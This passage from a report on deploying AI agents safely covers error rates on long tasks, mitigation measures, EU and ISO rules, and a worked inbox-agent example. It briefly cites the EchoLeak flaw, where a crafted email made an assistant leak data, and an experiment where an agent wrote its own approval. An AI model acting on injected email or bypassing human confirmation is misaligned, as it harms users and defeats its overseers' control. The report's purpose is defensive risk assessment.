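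Zhao also tested whether the same steps are equally reliable in short and long tasks. A small open model calculated a chain of numbers, each from the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 72% when it had 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell to about that of a short task. The problems were artificial, but the results give a good reason to test agents on jobs as long as the ones they will do in use, and to split long jobs at points where someone can check an intermediate result.

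*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest update that, by November 2026, leading models could complete tasks that take an expert about a working week. But performance depends heavily on the type of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. A buyer therefore can't assume that a published horizon applies to a different job.

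A horizon also counts every unfinished task as a failure, whether the agent stopped and asked for help or deleted a database. To estimate the risk, the operator has to record these kinds of failure separately.

### Limiting the harm

Several measures reduce the harm from a failure even if nobody predicted or detected it.

| Measure | Main cost | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower conditions of use | The system does less of the work | Errors within those conditions, and undetected departures from them |
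| Permissions enforced outside the model | Setup work, and some tasks the agent can't finish | Harmful use of the access that remains |
| Reversible actions | Storage, and delay before changes become final | Damage nobody notices in time, and leaked information |
| Human confirmation | Staff time and waiting | Errors the reviewer misses |
| Safe fallback, such as read-only mode | Interrupted work | Failures that do not trigger it |
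| Staged release | Later benefits | Failures too rare to appear in the early stages |

Narrowing the conditions means shrinking the operational design domain, as Waymo did after the flood, preferably to limits that ordinary software can check.

Permissions still apply when a model loses an instruction or makes an error. If Summer Yue's mail server had blocked deletions from the agent's account, the agent would have done little damage when it lost her instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and running its tools in a sandbox. But an agent can also cause harm through access it is permitted to have. The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. An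 agent that reads emails from strangers should therefore not be able both to open confidential files and to send messages outside the company.

Operators also have to test the permissions, since a misconfiguration let Claude models reach real companies in the 2026 incidents. A tester can log in with the agent's credentials and try each forbidden action.

Human confirmation works only if the software holds the action until a person approves it. Otherwise an agent can write its own approval, as one did in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. Requests for approval should also be rare enough that people read them. When most alarms are false, temporarily switching the agent to read-only mode often takes less effort than a human review.

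A fallback needs a safe state to return to. A car can stop at the roadside, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither the old location nor the new one. The database should therefore apply either all of a group of related changes or none of them.

In a staged release, the operator gives the system more freedom as evidence accumulates. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* examines a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approved actions in a row. Ten actions are too few, and they are also a biased sample, because each rejection resets the count and leaves only actions that a reviewer approved. A clean run may therefore reflect the reviewer's care rather than the agent's. The operator should judge the agent by everything it proposed, including the actions the reviewer rejected. Even then, an early stage of 1,000 actions has a 90% chance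 of not revealing a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their environment, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article also covers adversarial examples and systems that keep learning after release, but it does not set a maximum failure rate.

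An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applications could be.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the intended design is inadequate in some situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Waymo's car on the flooded road is an example, since no part had broken. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits brittle generalisation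 better than a standard that covers only malfunctions, and the same division of scenarios would work for AI agents.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to manage a shared inbox by archiving messages, answering customers and deleting junk. Testers gave it 300 independent cases of each action, including some in sessions long enough for compaction, and found no errors. The bound is therefore 1% for each action.

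| Action | Times a week | Errors a week at the bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1,500 | 15 | Allow, because staff can still find the message |
| Reply | 400 | 4 | Let the agent write drafts, which a person checks and sends |
| Delete | 100 | 1 | Move to a trash folder for 30 days, and block permanent deletion on the mail server |

The company would tolerate about one wrong reply a year. At 20,800 replies a year, showing by testing alone that the agent meets this target would take about 62,400 trials without an error. Checking each draft for 30 seconds would take a little over three hours a week. If the true error rate is 1% and the reviewer catches 90% of errors, about 21 wrong replies a year still go out. Checking drafts therefore also misses the target, unless the true error rate is much lower than the bound. The company decides to use the agent only for routine questions,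 where a wrong answer is easy to correct, and leaves refunds and contracts to its staff.

Someone also checks the trash folder every week, because a 30-day delay protects a message only if somebody notices it is missing. The company keeps sessions short enough to need no compaction and pins the standing rules in case that limit fails. If the rules are missing from the context, or the approval software stops working, the mail server switches the agent's account to read-only.

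For the first month, the agent handles only one team's mail. If it tries to send a message without approval, the company pauses the trial until it knows the cause. The company repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the summariser or a setting.

For an agent that works on the company's order database, the decision is stricter because one wrong command can change thousands of records, and other systems may act on them within minutes. Backups only partly limit the harm, since restoring a midnight backup at four in the afternoon loses 16 hours of orders. The agent therefore gets read-only access to the live database and tries its changes on a copy, and a person reviews them before applying them to the live database. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would not justify direct write access, because at 10,000 changes a day the bound on the failure rate would still allow about one bad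 change a day.
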